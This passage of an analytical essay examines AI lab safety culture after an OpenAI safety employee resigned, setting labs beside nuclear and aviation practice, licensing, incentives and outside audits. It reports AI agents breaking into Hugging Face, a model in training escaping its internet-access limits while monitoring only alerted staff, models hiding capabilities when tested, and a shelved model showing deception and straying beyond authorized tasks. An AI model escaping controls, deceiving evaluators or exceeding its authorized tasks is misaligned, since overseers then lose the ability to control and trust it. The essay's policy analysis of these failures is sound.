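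OpenAI releases models, looks for problems and improves its safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as models become more capable. He cited the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese account of Robinson's essay, describes a second failure, in which a model in training got around the limits on its internet access after OpenAI had strengthened its controls. The monitoring system was supposed to shut the model down automatically, but it only alerted employees.

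Robinson wanted labs to run "like nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with layers of protection and slow planning, so that one person's mistake can't lead to disaster. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he also wrote that he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping planes, reactors or the financial system safe. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do."

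OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It said it was strengthening security in its testing environments, working more with outside evaluators, improving its monitoring and training models to do their tasks responsibly. These changes could well prevent another escape, but they don't address whom OpenAI hires, which was a large part of Robinson's complaint.

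Some readers saw Robinson as one more rich former employee. 爱范儿 quotes a demand that everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose their shares, and Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026) asked in its headline whether he was a reliable narrator. Disclosure would be reasonable, but Robinson's wealth has no bearing on whether OpenAI employs people who have run reactors. The company could settle that question by publishing how many it employs.

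Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture, but he didn't expect the company to fix it alone and concluded that stronger incentives for safety had to come from outside. He wrote that perhaps he should have stayed to fight for changes in "staffing and culture", but that he and his colleagues were too rushed to consider big changes. He also described his former colleagues as smart, hardworking and trying to make good choices, so he evidently didn't think OpenAI had simply hired the wrong people.

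### Who has come from other dangerous industries

Robinson's remark about his colleagues is one person's memory of a company with thousands of employees. If 1% of them had worked in such industries, and he knew the backgrounds of 200 random colleagues, there would be a 13% chance that none of the 200 had. But he worked in safety, where such people would presumably end up, so his remark is stronger evidence than this calculation suggests.

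The publicly known backgrounds of a few of OpenAI's safety staff fit his account. The head of preparedness came from Anthropic. Jasmine Wang, one of the three people OpenAI fired in October, had helped lead its work on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable, and British regulators have long required one for nuclear sites and oil platforms. Wang had previously led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Korbak and colleagues. Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Korbak had worked at Anthropic. The people using this method from older industries at OpenAI had learned about safety in AI.

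The best-known recruit from a comparable field is probably Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency. He joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and sat on its safety and security committee. His experience in keeping intruders out is useful to a lab, but it is quite different from experience in running a dangerous machine. Technology companies have also hired nuclear specialists, mainly to obtain electricity for data centers.

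Someone who has worked at a nuclear plant could set up a system for reporting near misses, run drills and notice when an alarm goes off and nothing stops, but they couldn't tell whether a model's behavior is deceptive. To do this work at a lab, they would need to pass its values interview and have enough standing for engineers to listen to them.

### Licences and oaths

A licence would give someone outside the lab a say in who does the work. It might help most when an employee wants to refuse a request. An engineer who says "I could lose my licence" has a better argument against a rushed approval than one who says it feels wrong, and the manager can't just ask another engineer, because that engineer could lose a licence too.

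Licensing every AI engineer would be hard to justify. Examiners need a settled body of knowledge, and an exam on AI could be out of date within a year. Models also write much of the code. It would make more sense to license only the few people who approve a large training run or a release, and to examine them as thoroughly as reactor operators are.

Even then, a licence might not be enough. The Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA owed a duty to the regulator, yet some didn't report the test pilot's slow response to MCAS. American financial advisers have public disciplinary records, but many firms hire offenders anyway. A licensing body would therefore need the power to bar people from the job and to protect those who defy their employers. But if it punished every breach of confidentiality, a lab could threaten a whistleblower's whole career and not just one job.

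An oath would be easier to introduce but would probably have less effect. In one study, telling software developers to consider a code of ethics had no observable effect on their decisions, and there's little reason to expect more from an oath that nobody enforces. It might still help an engineer raise a concern in a meeting where everyone had taken the same oath.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

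Unlike a reactor crew, which tries to keep a well-understood machine within known limits, an AI lab tries to build something new. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) point out that everyone agrees a plane that could crash is unsafe, but people disagree about which effects of AI are harmful and how much harm is acceptable. They applied a hazard analysis method from older industries to three kinds of AI system, including a warning system for infections in premature babies and an automated insulin injector, and found that its main steps worked with some adaptation. This suggests that labs can borrow nuclear power's methods more easily than its standards.

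INPO's analysis of accidents is useful because many similar plants run for decades, so a valve that sticks at one plant may later stick at another. A lab, however, replaces its models within months, and the next one may fail in a new way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that older industries became safer by learning from accidents, which won't work if the first serious AI accident is irreversible. But Robinson argues that if labs have to get safety nearly right the first time, they have an even greater need for people who are good at careful planning.

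A model may recognize that it is being tested and hide what it can do. Nobody in nuclear power has had to deal with that, because a reactor does not behave differently during an inspection, though its crew may.

The biggest difference between nuclear utilities and AI labs is probably competition. In 1979 most American utilities had regional monopolies, so a plant manager lost nothing by telling another how to prevent an accident. AI labs compete for customers and staff, and it isn't clear that an accident at one would hurt the others overall. Suppose a scandal at one lab costs a rival $2 billion through new restrictions but brings it $5 billion in new business. The rival gains $3 billion and has no selfish reason to prevent the scandal. If the restrictions cost it $10 billion instead, it would lose $5 billion overall and would want the other lab inspected. A law that made labs pay for one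 another's accidents could also give them a financial reason to want such inspections.

### The case that incentives decide

A lab's safety culture may not depend much on who works there. Competition, deadlines and share ownership would influence any workforce, and even former nuclear reactor operators would soon prioritize releasing products on schedule.

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives to warn them about security months before OpenAI's agents escaped. Executives told them that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report. But if the account is right, OpenAI had hired people who saw the danger and spoke up, and their warnings made no difference.

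Owning shares can influence even people who don't consider themselves greedy. An Anthropic employee with the estimated average stake of more than $40 million loses at least $400,000 if a delay lowers the share price by 1%. Owning shares can also encourage caution, because a disaster would lower the price too. If a disaster would halve the price, the employee's expected loss from releasing the model equals the loss from delaying it when release has a 2% chance of causing one. Below 2%, the employee is financially better off with release, however many people outside the company a disaster would hurt. Interviewers would struggle to find engineers unaffected by such sums.

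*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that accidents come from the way people, technology and institutions interact, and can happen even when every part works as intended. It assumes that the people involved generally act in good faith. AUC is a common score for how well a model performs, and the title echoes Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which shifted attention from reckless drivers to the companies that made the cars.

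According to Kroll and colleagues, the conditions that precede disasters are widespread in information technology, including constant rush, weak internal controls, short-term financial thinking and a habit of avoiding bad news. At Boeing, they write, business pressure suppressed safety work on MCAS. The company told regulators that the system's success on a military tanker was sufficient evidence, although the 737 MAX version differed in important ways. Kroll and colleagues accept that culture matters but warn that a company can't install it like a component.

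In *Taming Prometheus*, a 2009 review, the sociologist Susan Silbey criticized the use of safety culture to explain accidents. She argued that talk of safety culture often treats culture as something managers can engineer and ignores power by assuming that everyone in an organization wants the same thing. Such talk also tends to shift responsibility from the people who set budgets and deadlines to workers at the bottom, whose attitudes the company then tries to improve. An AI lab would make this mistake if it sent its engineers on a safety course after an accident caused by a release date they hadn't chosen.

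If ownership is the problem, one answer is to nationalize the labs. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that Congress could oversee labs more rigorously than venture capitalists have. That may be true, but publicly owned organizations face pressure too. NASA had no shareholders, and pressure to meet its schedules still contributed to the loss of two shuttles.

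### Why rules still need people

The labs' own rules leave a lot to the judgment of the people who apply them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for big decisions like pausing development, often without making clear who has the final say. Two people could therefore comply with the same policy and make opposite decisions.

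Good rules and good staff also make each other more useful. Suppose, using invented figures, that thorough testers find a dangerous flaw 80% of the time and halfhearted ones 40%. Suppose also that 90% of reported flaws lead to a delay under a firm rule, and 30% when managers decide without one. The rule then raises the chance that a dangerous flaw leads to a delay from 24% to 72% with thorough testers, and from 12% to 36% with halfhearted ones.

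| Chance that a dangerous flaw delays the release | Firm rule | No rule |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough testers | 72% | 24% |
| Halfhearted testers | 36% | 12% |

Replacing halfhearted testers with thorough ones adds 36 percentage points with a firm rule but only 12 without one. If this is roughly right, careful hiring helps most at the labs with the strictest rules and least at those that rely on good people instead of rules.

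Kroll and colleagues emphasize systems, but they also want senior safety jobs and a culture that accepts and rewards "curmudgeons", people who are critical to the point of being difficult. Companies can partly achieve this through hiring, but it works only if they keep these people even when they annoy their colleagues. Korbak and colleagues call the freedom to work with outside experts without fear, together with well-defined procedures for doing so, "an essential safety mechanism".

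### The model OpenAI shelved

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to a Reuters story that month, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

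This decision counts against the simplest version of the incentives view, which predicts that a company in a race would have released the model anyway. A better version, which includes the risks of release, can explain it. By September, lawmakers wanted new rules, and Altman had publicly backed Amodei's call to slow down. So soon after the July incident, an accident with a model that had failed OpenAI's own tests would have been hard for the company to survive. The delay was also short, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

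The timing suggests that circumstances mattered more than staffing. If The New York Times is right, OpenAI had put deadlines ahead of warnings only months earlier, with many of the same employees. A public disaster can change what executives fear faster than a company can replace its workforce. Still, a few important people were new. The head of preparedness had arrived in February, and 爱范儿 notes that Paul Christiano, who had warned of a real risk of irreversibly losing control of AI, had joined the board a few weeks before Robinson's essay appeared.

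The decision also depended on people who ran tests the model could fail and reported that it had failed. Korbak had investigated why Astra-type models had become harder to monitor through the reasoning they write out as they work.

OpenAI's records could help show why it didn't release the model. The standard that the model failed would deserve most of the credit if OpenAI wrote it before the July incident and applied it without much argument. The safety staff would deserve most of the credit if they had to talk executives out of a release. If OpenAI had released earlier models with similar results, the most likely explanation would be fear of another scandal.

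### Requirements from outside

Labs have voluntarily promised little about culture. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, scored the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less on risk culture. Anthropic had the best overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audits, and only Anthropic gave a detailed description of a senior executive responsible for risk.

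These scores are for documents, and a lab could have an excellent culture without writing it down. Still, the labs could improve a great deal just by copying one another, since a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

California's law SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety policies and fines them up to $1 million for violating them. The maximum fine is less than a millionth of what Anthropic was worth after its shares went on sale. A lab can also reduce its legal risk by promising less, because the fine is for breaking its own policy.

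At the end of September 2026, AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, describes as a hastily written, non-binding pledge. According to the Reuters story *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to its request to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027.

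The companies therefore have to hire auditors before they know what standards the auditors will apply. Four weeks is also too short to recruit a team from aviation or nuclear power. A company without a safety team will probably staff one by moving people from other jobs, while one that already has a team may not have to change anything. A team set up only to meet a deadline could end up as outnumbered as the risk officer in Hendrycks and colleagues' story.

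The choice of auditor matters just as much, because an auditor picked and paid by the company it audits may lose the client if it finds too much. INPO largely avoids this problem, because its members pay for it jointly and no single plant can dismiss its inspectors. The six companies could create a similar joint body and lend it staff. An OpenAI engineer, for example, might spend two weeks examining how Meta tests its models. The companies would have to protect trade secrets and satisfy competition authorities. Someone would also need the power to stop a release when a lab ignored a bad grade, as the NRC could close Peach Bottom. A non-binding accord does not give anyone that power.
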